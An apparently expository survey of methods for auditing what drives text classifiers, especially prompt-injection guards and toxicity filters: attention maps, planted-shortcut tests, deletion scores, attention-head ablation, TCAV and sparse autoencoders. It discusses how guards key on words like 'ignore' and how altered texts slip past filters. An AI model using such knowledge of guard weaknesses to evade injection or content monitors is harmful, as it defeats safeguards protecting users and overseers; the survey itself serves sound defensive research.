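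The picture is plausible because a person would also suspect the word "ignore". But it shows only that, on this sentence and in whatever layers and heads it covers, "ignore" received much more attention weight in one guard than in the other. It can't show that the weight caused the verdict, since a word with a large attention weight can contribute little to the output. Replacing "ignore" and measuring the change in the logit would directly test the word's effect on the verdict.

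The choice of layer and head could also change which words look important, and the main text doesn't specify either. Attanasio and colleagues plotted attention for "You are a smart woman", where deletion had already shown that "woman" drove the verdict. One head in the third layer concentrated on "a", but another head in that layer didn't, and by the tenth layer attention had moved to "smart" and "woman". Choosing among these maps could therefore support several different explanations of the same verdict.

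A single sentence also can't show whether the pattern is related to errors, because Protect AI v2 might put just as much weight on "ignore" in sentences it accepts. Testing this would require comparing many accepted and rejected sentences that contain the word.

Li and Liu are probably right about Protect AI v2 in general, but the better evidence is the later test in which removing the trigger words reversed more than half of its rejections. Their claim that the retrained guard, InjecGuard, bases its prediction on the meaning of the whole input is weaker. Attention could also be spread evenly if the guard relied on format or sentence length, and its later false alarms on tool outputs suggest that format does affect it.

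## Experiments with planted shortcuts that check the explanations

We don't know for certain which words made Protect AI v2 flag the programmer's sentence, so we can't tell whether an explanation of that verdict is right. Comparing explanations with the words people highlight only shows which ones are plausible. Explanation methods also disagree considerably. In one film review, gradient length gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling score.

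That example comes from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), which proposed a way to check such explanations. They plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and then see which attribution methods find it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, describes the protocol as important because researchers know what the model relied on.

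### How the protocol works

Bastings and colleagues used three datasets. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, averaging about 20 tokens, and IMDB contains reviews about ten times longer. The third, Toxicity, consists of Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of them toxic. They copied random texts from each dataset, inserted invented tokens at random positions, and labelled each copy by a rule about those tokens, regardless of what the text said. These copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger, so about one training text in six followed the rule.

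The experiments used three rules. The tokens #0 and #1 stand for the two labels, and "ctx" stands for an extra token. The comments in the table are illustrations.

| Shortcut | Rule | A comment the rule makes toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | #1 means toxic and #0 means harmless | Thanks for #1 fixing the date |
| Token in context | #1 and #0 count only if ctx is also present | Thanks ctx for fixing #1 the date |
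| Ordered pair | #0 and #1 both appear, and the first gives the label | Thanks #1 for fixing #0 the date |

For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted only one of the two tokens into some of the original texts without changing their labels. This gave BERT examples in which a single token did not affect the label.

They then checked that BERT had learned the rules. On test sets in which every text contained a shortcut, BERT models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7 per cent, while those trained only on the original data scored 50 per cent, which is chance. Nothing else in those texts predicts the label, so the models trained on the mixed data must have used the planted tokens. On unmodified Wikipedia comments, planting the shortcuts lowered BERT's accuracy by an average of only 0.2 points, from 93.2 per cent.

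An attribution method passes if it ranks the planted tokens first. Let $G(x)$ be the planted tokens in text $x$, let $k$ be their number, and let $T_r(x)$ be the $r$ tokens with the highest attributions. Over a test set $D$,

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|T_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}, \qquad \text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\min\{r : G(x) \subseteq T_r(x)\}.$$

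Mean rank is how far down the list an auditor has to read, on average, to find every planted token. The best possible value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair. If a method ranks the two tokens of a pair 1st and 40th, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 40. If it ranks them 3rd and 4th, its precision is 0 and its rank is 4. The second ranking may be more useful to someone who reads the top five words.

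### Which methods found the planted tokens

The table gives the results for BERT on Toxicity. The settings for LIME are the number of altered copies it makes and what replaces the words it removes.

| Method and settings | Precision, single token | Precision, in context | Precision, ordered pair | Rank, single token | Rank, in context | Rank, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
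| Gradient of logit, mean of entries | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 48 | 70 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 33 | 88 | 69 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 33 | 88 | 69 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 3 | 92 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, mask baseline | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 4 | 65 | 41 |
| Integrated gradients, probability, mask baseline | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 31 | 66 | 50 |
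| LIME, 100 copies, unknown-word token | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 6 | 82 | 28 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies, unknown-word token | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1 | 77 | 21 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies, mask token | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1 | 80 | 12 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies, nothing | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1 | 78 | 28 |

The length of the gradient, one of the simplest methods, was almost perfect. It did nearly as well on film reviews, where the other methods again fell behind on pairs. These are the precision figures, with LIME and integrated gradients in their best settings from the first table:

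| Method | SST2, single token | SST2, in context | SST2, ordered pair | IMDB, single token | IMDB, in context | IMDB, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

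This seems to conflict with Attanasio and colleagues' advice against using gradients for their misogyny classifier. But in "You are a smart woman", the gradient ranked "woman" first, though only narrowly. That explanation would score perfectly on precision at $k$, which depends only on the order of the words. For BERT, then, gradient length seems good for shortlisting suspicious words, but poor for measuring how much each one mattered or in which direction it pushed the verdict.

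Settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of the gradient instead of taking its length cut precision on the single-token shortcut from 0.99 to 0.41, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. Integrated gradients with a mask baseline scored 0.70 on the logit, slightly ahead of LIME with 100 copies, but only 0.28 on the probability, behind even gradient times input. Increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, while increasing the number of LIME copies from 100 to 1,000 raised its score from 0.67 to 0.98. Gradient length gave the same results on the logit and the probability, as expected, since saturation doesn't change its ranking.

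This ranking may not hold for other networks. When Bastings and colleagues ran the same test on a recurrent network, gradient times input scored a perfect 1.00 on the single-token Toxicity shortcut and gradient length scored 0.37. Each figure also comes from a single trained model. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on DeBERTa or on an injection detector, although it would take little work, since the deepset guard's 546 training texts would need only about 109 planted ones.

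### Why pairs matter with two-way attention

A single-token shortcut barely tests whether an attribution method handles context mixing, because the CLS position can draw directly on the vector for the shortcut token #1 without using the other words. An ordered pair is a better test because the network has to combine information about two tokens and their positions to predict the label.

Under causal attention, a model can't combine information from the two planted tokens before the second one's position. BERT can combine it at either token, at CLS, or at some unrelated word. A method that assigns importance to vectors inside the network, as Value Zeroing does layer by layer, might therefore point to the position where the information was combined. Input attribution should still pick out both planted tokens, since removing either one breaks the rule.

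LIME mostly failed to rank both planted tokens near the top for the token-in-context shortcut. Its precision of 0.59 and mean rank of 77 suggest that it usually put one near the top and the other far down the list. If a prompt-injection detector is triggered only when "ignore" and "instructions" appear together, LIME might highlight "ignore" alone. An auditor who then tried "ignore" in other harmless sentences would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the word plays no part in the shortcut.

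Bastings and colleagues also tested texts in which the planted rule always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar. This counts against a less worrying explanation for the low scores. BERT would call most Wikipedia comments harmless anyway, so a planted pair that means "harmless" often doesn't change its prediction, and LIME would be right to give the pair little weight.

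### Deletion scores and unfamiliar text

Planting a shortcut requires retraining the guard, but an auditor can compute the two scores that Mathew and colleagues used on hate speech without retraining. These are comprehensiveness (removing the highest-ranked words) and sufficiency (keeping only those words). Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, averaged each score over four sizes of explanation, from 5 to 50 per cent of the text. The objection to both scores is that they depend on text unlike anything in the training data. To measure sufficiency at 10 per cent, for example, a researcher might give the guard the word "ignore" and nine mask tokens. If the probability changes, the cause may be the missing words or the unusual input.

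Hase and colleagues make the objection more precise. They point out that, for a given trained network, replacing the words must have caused the change in the verdict, because the researcher changed nothing else. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, and its response to text unlike its training data depends partly on its random initial weights. Their example is a BERT trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, so every explanation compares the verdict with the model's output for that token, which the training data never determined.

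They measured the effect of the filler by removing the same random tokens in five different ways. On SST2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower when they replaced the tokens' vectors with zeros than when they used mask tokens. Because the removed tokens were the same, the gap must come from the filler. LIME's precision on the ordered pair also varied with the filler, from 0.58 to 0.78. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token worked best because, unlike the mask token, it appeared during BERT's fine-tuning.

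The choice of filler doesn't always matter this much. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports that deleting words and masking them gave similar sufficiency scores in four fine-tuned models, including BERT and ModernBERT. In tests on text-generating models, *ICE* (2026) found that the effect of the token-removal method on faithfulness depended on the model, language and dataset.

One remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with at least half of its words removed. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points and made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with gaps. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3. The two scores come from different networks, so the fall isn't a direct measure of the error, but it suggests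 that unfamiliar text had inflated the higher score.

High scores can also come from search alone. Hase and colleagues tried up to 1,000 random sets of words for each text and kept whichever scored best. This beat LIME on sufficiency in nine out of ten comparisons. A set of words can thus score well because it happens to raise the network's confidence, even if the network doesn't rely on those words when it processes the whole text.

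Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, took the same approach with RoBERTa. In half of each training batch, they masked anywhere from none to all of the words, and they left the other half intact. Accuracy on full texts didn't drop across 16 datasets, though training took up to about twice as many passes over the data. When every word was masked, an ordinary RoBERTa was less accurate on average than always guessing the most common class, while the retrained version was about as accurate as that guess.

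They then masked the words that each method ranked highest, a tenth of the text at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking random words. On SST2, the loss exceeded that from random masking by 51.6 points for deleting one word at a time, 31.8 points for integrated gradients and 12.2 points for gradient length. For gradient times input, the loss was 3.7 points smaller than that from random masking.

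Gradient length did far worse here than in the planted test, mainly because methods score higher on this test if they identify which words support the verdict rather than oppose it. When Madsen and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, deletion's lead shrank to 16.6 points. The comparison also favours deletion because both the method and the test mask words, and the network was trained on masked text.

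Madsen and colleagues object to planted shortcuts because a network trained on planted data is not the one in use, so its results may not carry over. This criticism is fair and applies to any audit of a published guard, but their own method also needs a specially trained network. A developer could fine-tune a guard with masking before release, whereas an outside auditor examining Protect AI's guard as it stands can use neither approach.

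Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to avoid retraining by removing words only in part. They zero a random share of the entries in each word's vector, and the share depends on the word's attribution. To compare the scores, they counted how often each one rated a real attribution above a random one:

| Score | Words removed whole | Words removed in part |
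|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

These are poor results, since guessing would give about 0.5. Ties may explain some of the low figures, because a tie counts as a failure. The comparison is also valid only if real attributions are more faithful than random ones. Two of the five methods that Zhao and Aletras used were gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and both did badly on BERT in the planted test. Their explanations may be no better than random ones, in which case even a good faithfulness score would be no higher for them.

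Recent work still raises this objection. The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, among other things, that the model has trained on the kind of altered input used to explain it. But deletion tests are still common. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), for instance, tests a new attribution method on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers by removing the most or least relevant tokens first.

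### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

A researcher who plants a shortcut knows which tokens to look for, but an auditor usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what difference this makes with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment, they trained a network to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to every training image of a child before puberty. They compared this network with one that didn't rely on the tag.

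When the image contained the tag and the network relied on it, the explanations usually highlighted it. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, integrated gradients scored 0.67 against an explanation that marked only the tag. But it still scored 0.46 for the network that didn't rely on the tag, so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly conclude that the network relied on it. The same mistake is possible when a guard's explanation highlights "ignore". The precision figures from BERT don't measure how common this mistake is, because they cover only networks that had learned the shortcut.

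Adebayo and colleagues used images without the tag to test whether explanations could reveal an unknown shortcut, and concluded that they gave no reliable warning. Their figures are less clear than that conclusion, because for three of the four methods the explanations from the faulty and normal networks were only weakly similar, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39. However, an auditor who has only the faulty network would have no normal explanations to compare against.

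They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, a gradient method, whether or not people had been warned about possible shortcuts. SmoothGrad's explanations therefore made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only for people who had the warning and used TCAV, a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance.

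*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, proposing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Shortcuts may also be easier to find in text than in images when the shortcut is a single word. If "ignore" is a shortcut, it appears in every text where it matters, so an auditor who collects attributions over thousands of flagged texts could notice it without suspecting it first. A cue such as the format of a tool output has no single word to highlight, much like the blurred backgrounds that Adebayo and colleagues' methods failed to reveal reliably even when the researchers knew about them.

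An attribution method can also be biased toward certain words or positions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests this on BERT and ModernBERT with data in which no word or position should predict the label. If a method still favours some of them, the bias probably comes from the method. A frequent word that tops many explanations is therefore worth testing further, for example by replacing it, before calling it a trigger.

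### How closely planted tokens resemble real cues

The invented tokens in BERT's training data were unusually easy to learn because they appeared in a sixth of the texts and always predicted the label when the rule applied. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a more natural shortcut, actors' names in film reviews. They used GPT-2, partly because causal attention makes information easier to trace, so the results may not hold for encoders.

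One actor's name appeared only in negative reviews and another's only in positive ones. Together, the reviews containing these names made up 0.3 per cent of the training set, or about 75 reviews. After training, GPT-2 classified 84 per cent of positive reviews correctly with their original names, but 54 per cent when the "negative" actor's name replaced one of them. When each name appeared in 0.1 per cent of reviews and matched its usual label only 80 per cent of the time, accuracy still fell by 4 points on reviews that contradicted the association. Rare and imperfect cues can therefore affect a classifier, which makes it more plausible that a word like "ignore" affects a prompt-injection detector.

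Eshuijs and colleagues also compared the scores that attribution methods gave to a planted name and to a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did, as in most of the tests on BERT. But this comparison covers only the name, so it doesn't show whether an auditor would have picked the name out of the whole review.

Real trigger words also differ from planted tokens in two other ways. BERT learned what #1 meant only from the planted texts, but "ignore" already has a meaning from pretraining and behaves much like "disregard". A planted text also contains only one source of evidence for its label, while a real attack may contain several trigger words, a suspicious format and a harmful request, so a deletion test may miss any one of them. Identity terms in toxicity filters are closer to the single-token case, and Bastings and colleagues cite them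 as a natural example, but hateful comments about a group usually contain other hateful words, so the group's name is rarely the only evidence.

A method that misses planted tokens under such easy conditions will probably do no better on a real cue such as "ignore", and it may still miss real cues even if it finds the planted ones. Gradient times input might be an exception, because it depends on the token's own vector, and an invented token's vector may be unusual. A more realistic test for guards would plant an ordinary word such as "invoice", with 80 per cent of its occurrences in attacks and the rest in harmless requests. Running the same explanations on a guard trained without the planted word would show how many false alarms they produce.

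## Interventions on attention heads and internal concepts

Attributions and planted shortcuts concern a guard's input words. If the weights are open, an auditor can also change the network's internals and see whether the classification changes. Researchers have tried this on toxicity classifiers by switching off single attention heads and by shifting the CLS vector towards a concept such as negative emotion.

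### Zeroing a head and patching it

The attention step at position $i$ adds up the outputs of all its heads. If $z_i^{h}$ is the output of head $h$ and $W_O^{h}$ is the matrix that projects it back to full length, the sum is

$$o_i = \sum_h W_O^{h} z_i^{h} + b.$$

Zero-ablation sets one head's $z_i^{h}$ to zero at every position and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Activation patching instead replaces $z_i^{h}$ with the same head's output on another text. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of language models, describes the classic version of patching, in which the researcher corrupts an input, restores the original activations at chosen layers and positions, and measures how much of the original output returns.

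Zeroing an attention head's output and patching in its output from another comment can have different effects. Suppose a head adds 2 to the toxicity logit of every harmless comment and 3 to that of every toxic one. Zeroing the head lowers a toxic comment's logit by 3. Patching in its output from a harmless comment lowers the logit by only 1, which is the part that depends on toxicity. Zeroing also lowers every harmless comment's logit by 2, so the classifier labels more comments "non-toxic", whether or not they are toxic.

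For the programmer's sentence, an auditor could patch in a head's output from "Can I fix this warning appeared in my code?", which replaces "ignore" with "fix" and has the same number of tokens. If the injection score fell, the head would be carrying some of the information that distinguishes the two words. Neither method isolates the effect of a single word, because context mixing combines information from different tokens.

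### One dominant head on Jigsaw

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets each. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups that GPT-3 generated. Each network has 12 layers of 12 heads, and they zeroed all 144 heads one at a time. (They call this activation patching, although they insert zeros and not another text's activations.)

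They first ran the test on 10,000 unaltered texts, half of them toxic. They then slightly altered a separate set of 7,400 texts and repeated the test on the altered copies that had been misclassified. Accuracy on these copies starts near zero because only misclassified copies were selected. In the table, L6H1 means head 1 in layer 6, counting from zero.

| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered text (%) | Head that matters most there | Points lost without it | Best head to remove on altered text | Points regained |
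|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 78.35 | L9H5 | 5.03 | L9H5 | 50.5 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 79.88 | L6H1 | 11.58 | L6H1 | 70.4 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.40 | L11H2 | 0.55 | L9H5 | 23.6 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 85.98 | L4H1 | 0.54 | L6H1 | 23.5 |

On Jigsaw, the classifier relies heavily on one head, and removing that head also corrects most of the errors on altered text. On ToxiGen, the classifier does not rely much on any single head for unaltered text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that ToxiGen's subtler statements require more distributed processing.

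The choice of head is stable. Picking heads using half of the altered texts and testing them on the other half gave results that differed by less than one point. The best head to remove was also the same on both datasets, which the paper treats as a property of the architecture. But both BERT classifiers started from the same pretrained weights, as did both RoBERTa classifiers, so the head's role may come from those weights instead. Repeating the test on a BERT with different pretraining would help settle this.

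### Which comments came back

The abstract describes the 70.4-point gain as a defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered text by at most 0.6 points, yet in the table removing L6H1 lowered it by 11.58 points. Both figures can be right because the test sets have different shares of toxic comments. The 11.58-point drop was measured on the balanced set, while the 0.6-point figure is for removing two heads, L6H1 and L5H2, on a set with Jigsaw's natural mix, in which 7.9 per cent of comments are toxic.

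A classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would score 92.1 per cent on the natural mix. Removing the two heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 94.45 to 93.89 per cent. Accuracy on this set depends little on detecting toxic comments, so it would barely change if removing a head made RoBERTa label more comments "non-toxic".

Such a head would also do well on the altered comments, because any change that pushed scores towards "non-toxic" would correct many of RoBERTa's errors on them. Furniturewala and Zubiaga altered 7,400 comments, of which only 583 were toxic, and the alterations caused RoBERTa to misclassify 2,415 copies. Even if those copies included all 583 toxic comments, the other 76 per cent would be harmless comments that RoBERTa now classified as toxic.

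Furniturewala and Zubiaga provide the data to check this. They removed the top two heads and measured accuracy on test sets with toxic shares from 10 to 90 per cent. If $t$ is the toxic share, accuracy on a mixed set is

$$A(t) = (1-t)\,A_{\text{harmless}} + t\,A_{\text{toxic}}.$$

This is a straight line, so extending it to $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ gives separate estimates for harmless and toxic texts. The table shows the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing two heads.

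| Classifier | Unaltered harmless | Unaltered toxic | Altered harmless | Altered toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | +1.3 | −20.8 | +74 | 0 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | +2.7 | −41.3 | +97 | 0 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | +0.9 | −2.1 | +34 | +13 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | −2.8 | +1.5 | +26 | +40 |

On Jigsaw, removing the two heads corrected RoBERTa's classification of nearly all the altered harmless comments and almost none of the altered toxic ones. These estimates fit the reported accuracy of 73.1 per cent, since correcting 97 per cent of the harmless comments, which made up 76 per cent of the altered set, would give an accuracy of about 73 per cent.

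RoBERTa's accuracies on the balanced and natural sets imply that removing the two heads would reduce the share of toxic comments it detects from about 63 per cent to about 21 per cent. On the natural set, it would miss roughly 240 more toxic comments but raise 186 fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy would change little.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret the sweep as confirmation that the Jigsaw heads selectively detect toxic text. The numbers fit that explanation, but they also fit a head that adds a similar amount to every comment's toxicity logit, as in the earlier example. Patching in the head's output from harmless comments could distinguish the two explanations. A comparison with a higher threshold is also missing. If a stricter threshold made RoBERTa miss as many toxic comments, RoBERTa might also accept most of the altered harmless ones, and the head would then offer no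 special protection.

On ToxiGen, results improved for altered texts of both classes, so a shift in predictions toward one class can't explain the gains. These gains are smaller, though, and removing two heads lowered performance by about 1.0 point for BERT and 0.7 for RoBERTa, slightly more than the maximum of 0.6 stated in the abstract.

### Differences between demographic groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also removed two heads from each classifier and compared the gains in accuracy on altered texts about different groups. For BERT on Jigsaw, accuracy rose by 67.1 points overall, by 49.7 points for comments mentioning Black people, and by 57.5 for those mentioning white people. The largest gains were 100 points for intellectual or learning disability and 90 for Hindus, but each of these groups had fewer than 30 altered comments. On ToxiGen, the gains ranged from 9.8 points for statements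 about Chinese people to 43.2 for those about Native Americans.

They conclude that individual heads encode biases specific to certain groups. On Jigsaw, the same pattern could arise because the groups differ in their share of toxic comments. If removing the heads corrects 74 per cent of the harmless comments and none of the toxic ones, a group whose altered comments are one-third toxic would gain about 49 points, and a group whose altered comments are 22 per cent toxic would gain about 58. Reporting harmless and toxic comments separately for each group would show whether anything else contributes to the pattern.

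They also contrast the disability groups, which gained least on ToxiGen, with comments about psychiatric or mental illness on Jigsaw, where accuracy reached 50 to 55 per cent. That is below the overall result for both Jigsaw classifiers, although they describe it as above the overall mean. The contrast is therefore poor evidence that different heads are involved in disability on the two datasets.

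### Heads in other guards

In Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard built on a text-generating model, the heads that mattered for unaltered ToxiGen statements were in layers 7 to 14. Removing a head in layer 1 helped most on altered statements, raising performance by 37.3 points. Nobody has measured how that removal affects performance on unaltered text, although the abstract seems to include this guard when it says the loss is at most 0.6 points.

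Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that the vulnerable head is in an earlier layer in larger models, but the evidence is weak. BERT and RoBERTa are nearly the same size and have the same number of layers, so the difference between layers 9 and 6 has little to do with scale. The only other evidence comes from one larger model, which also differs in its attention and training.

For prompt injection, the closest work is *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, which scores heads in a DeBERTa-v3 classifier. Two-thirds of its test prompts are benign. Tests of head removal on such a set should report false alarms and missed attacks separately, because overall accuracy would favour removals that make the classifier more permissive.

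### Testing for a concept

Attention heads have no obvious meaning to a moderator, who is more likely to ask whether a filter reacts to negative emotion or to insults. TCAV tests whether a model responds to a concept that the user defines with examples. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, it made people more cautious about a faulty image classifier than the other methods did. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) adapted TCAV to RoBERTa in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*.

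They chose 100 tweets for each concept and averaged the CLS vectors of five at a time, which gave 1,000 slightly different concept vectors $v$. If $r_x$ is the CLS vector of some other tweet $x$ and $h$ is the part of the classifier that turns it into the abuse logit, the sensitivity to the concept is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(r_x) \cdot v.$$

The sensitivity $S(x)$ is how fast the logit rises as $r_x$ moves along $v$. For example, if the gradient were $(0.5, -1)$ and the concept vector $(2, 0.5)$, the sensitivity would be $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so a small step along $v$ would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of 2,000 random tweets for which $S(x)$ is positive, averaged over the concept vectors.

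Nejadgholi and colleagues used the method to study anti-Asian abuse during the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared two classifiers trained on older, general abuse with one trained on tweets about East Asia from the pandemic (EA). Explicit abuse contains insults or profanity, while recognizing implicit abuse often requires knowing the context.

| Classifier's training data | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit abuse, EA examples | Random tweets |
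|---|---|---|---|
| Founta (general abuse) | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wikipedia (general abuse) | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EA | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The general classifiers appear to have learned only explicit abuse, but their performance on explicit and implicit abuse differed much less than this would suggest. The Founta classifier ranked a random abusive tweet above a random acceptable one 73 per cent of the time on a test set of mostly explicit abuse, and 69 per cent of the time on a mostly implicit set.

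The averaging step may explain why the scores are so extreme. If $h$ were linear, $h(r) = w \cdot r + b$, the sensitivity would be

$$S(x) = w \cdot v = h(v) - b,$$

which is the same for every tweet. The score for each concept vector would be 1 if the concept examples had an average logit above $b$ and 0 otherwise. RoBERTa's classification layer has one non-linear step, so this is only an approximation. But it suggests that a high score may mean little more than that the classifier already flags the concept examples. It also means that zero isn't neutral. An irrelevant direction should raise the logit about half the time, whereas a step towards these random tweets almost always lowered it.

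The original TCAV instead trains a linear classifier to separate concept examples from random ones and uses the direction that separates them. Nejadgholi and colleagues tried this and found that the results weren't reproducible because they depended so much on the choice of random tweets.

The researchers also used TCAV scores to find implicit abuse for retraining, by measuring how much adding a tweet to the explicit examples lowered the score. Adding 3,000 tweets chosen this way raised the Wikipedia classifier's ranking accuracy on the EA test set from 64 to 81 per cent, compared with 69 per cent after adding 4,000 tweets on which the classifier was least confident.

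### Sentiment and identity in Detoxify

Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) tested the RoBERTa version of Detoxify in *Towards Procedural Fairness*. They defined each level of sentiment by putting 100 adjectives into the template "They are ___". As a check, they also appended these sentences to random tweets and measured the average rise in the probability of toxicity.

| Concept | TCAV score for toxicity | Rise in probability |
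|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Negative | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Neutral | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Very positive | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Very negative and very positive, mixed | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The two measures agree except on the mixed concept. Nejadgholi and colleagues see this disagreement as a strength of TCAV, because the mixture isn't a coherent concept. An auditor might see it as a warning, because the TCAV score was almost zero for sentences that raised the probability by 11 points on average. Averaging the vectors of opposing examples can cancel them out.

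They then replaced the word "They" with the names of groups. With neutral adjectives, Detoxify's toxicity and insult scores were sensitive to every group tested except women and disabled people. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, sensitivity stayed high even with very positive adjectives. For disabled people, the classifier didn't respond to negative adjectives either, so it may miss abuse of that group. These differences remained despite training meant to reduce identity bias. But the test used only one sentence pattern. Appending the same sentences to ordinary comments would measure their effect on the score more directly.

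### Measuring how strongly a concept counts

A TCAV score gives the direction of an effect but not its size. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) added a magnitude score, the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the number of tweets. They tested whether a classifier treats negative emotion as enough to label a tweet abusive, whatever the context. They returned to the separating direction used in the original TCAV.

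They compared the score with results on 280 HateCheck sentences that describe a protected group in very negative terms. Half are hateful, and half condemn such descriptions. They measured accuracy at every threshold and subtracted the average from 1. A classifier that gives both halves the same scores gets 0.50.

| Classifier's training data | TCAV score | Magnitude | Failure to separate the halves |
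|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Jigsaw | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| TweetEval | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The Jigsaw and TweetEval classifiers have the same ordinary TCAV score, but the magnitude is highest for TweetEval, which didn't separate the two halves at all. In a second test, with unprotected groups and four separate emotions, TweetEval again had the highest magnitudes and the worst separation overall.

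The other two classifiers fit less well. For all four emotions, the Jigsaw classifier had a higher magnitude than the Civil Comments one but separated abusive from acceptable sentences better. Magnitude also depends on the scale of the logits, so doubling a classifier's logits would double its magnitude without changing any classification at a probability threshold of 0.5. Nejadgholi and colleagues advise using the scores only to compare classifiers, but differences in scale affect those comparisons too.

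### Probes and sparse features

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. The same is true of probes, such as those Doda trained to detect harmful requests, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts them among the most widely used interpretability tools. If a probe can predict from a guard's sixth layer whether a text is a question, that layer contains the information, but the guard may not use it.

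Existing probes for prompt injection use the internal activations of text-generating models. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tests such probes on Qwen and Gemma models. One is a logistic regression fitted separately at each layer to the vector at the prompt's last token. These probes are themselves the detectors, so they don't explain an existing encoder guard's classifications.

A sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody named in advance. It is a small network that rewrites an internal vector $x$ as a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from the list. A common training loss is

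$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |f_k|,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and try to infer what it represents.

Nobody seems to have published a sparse autoencoder for an encoder guard. The nearest work is Nadipalli (2025), *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, which trained sparse autoencoders on three layers of BERT models fine-tuned on film reviews, app reviews and news headlines. After fine-tuning on film reviews, features in the third layer responded to words such as "cast", "plot" and "director". Nadipalli examined only the three most variable features for each layer and didn't switch any off, so the study doesn't show whether they affected BERT's classifications.

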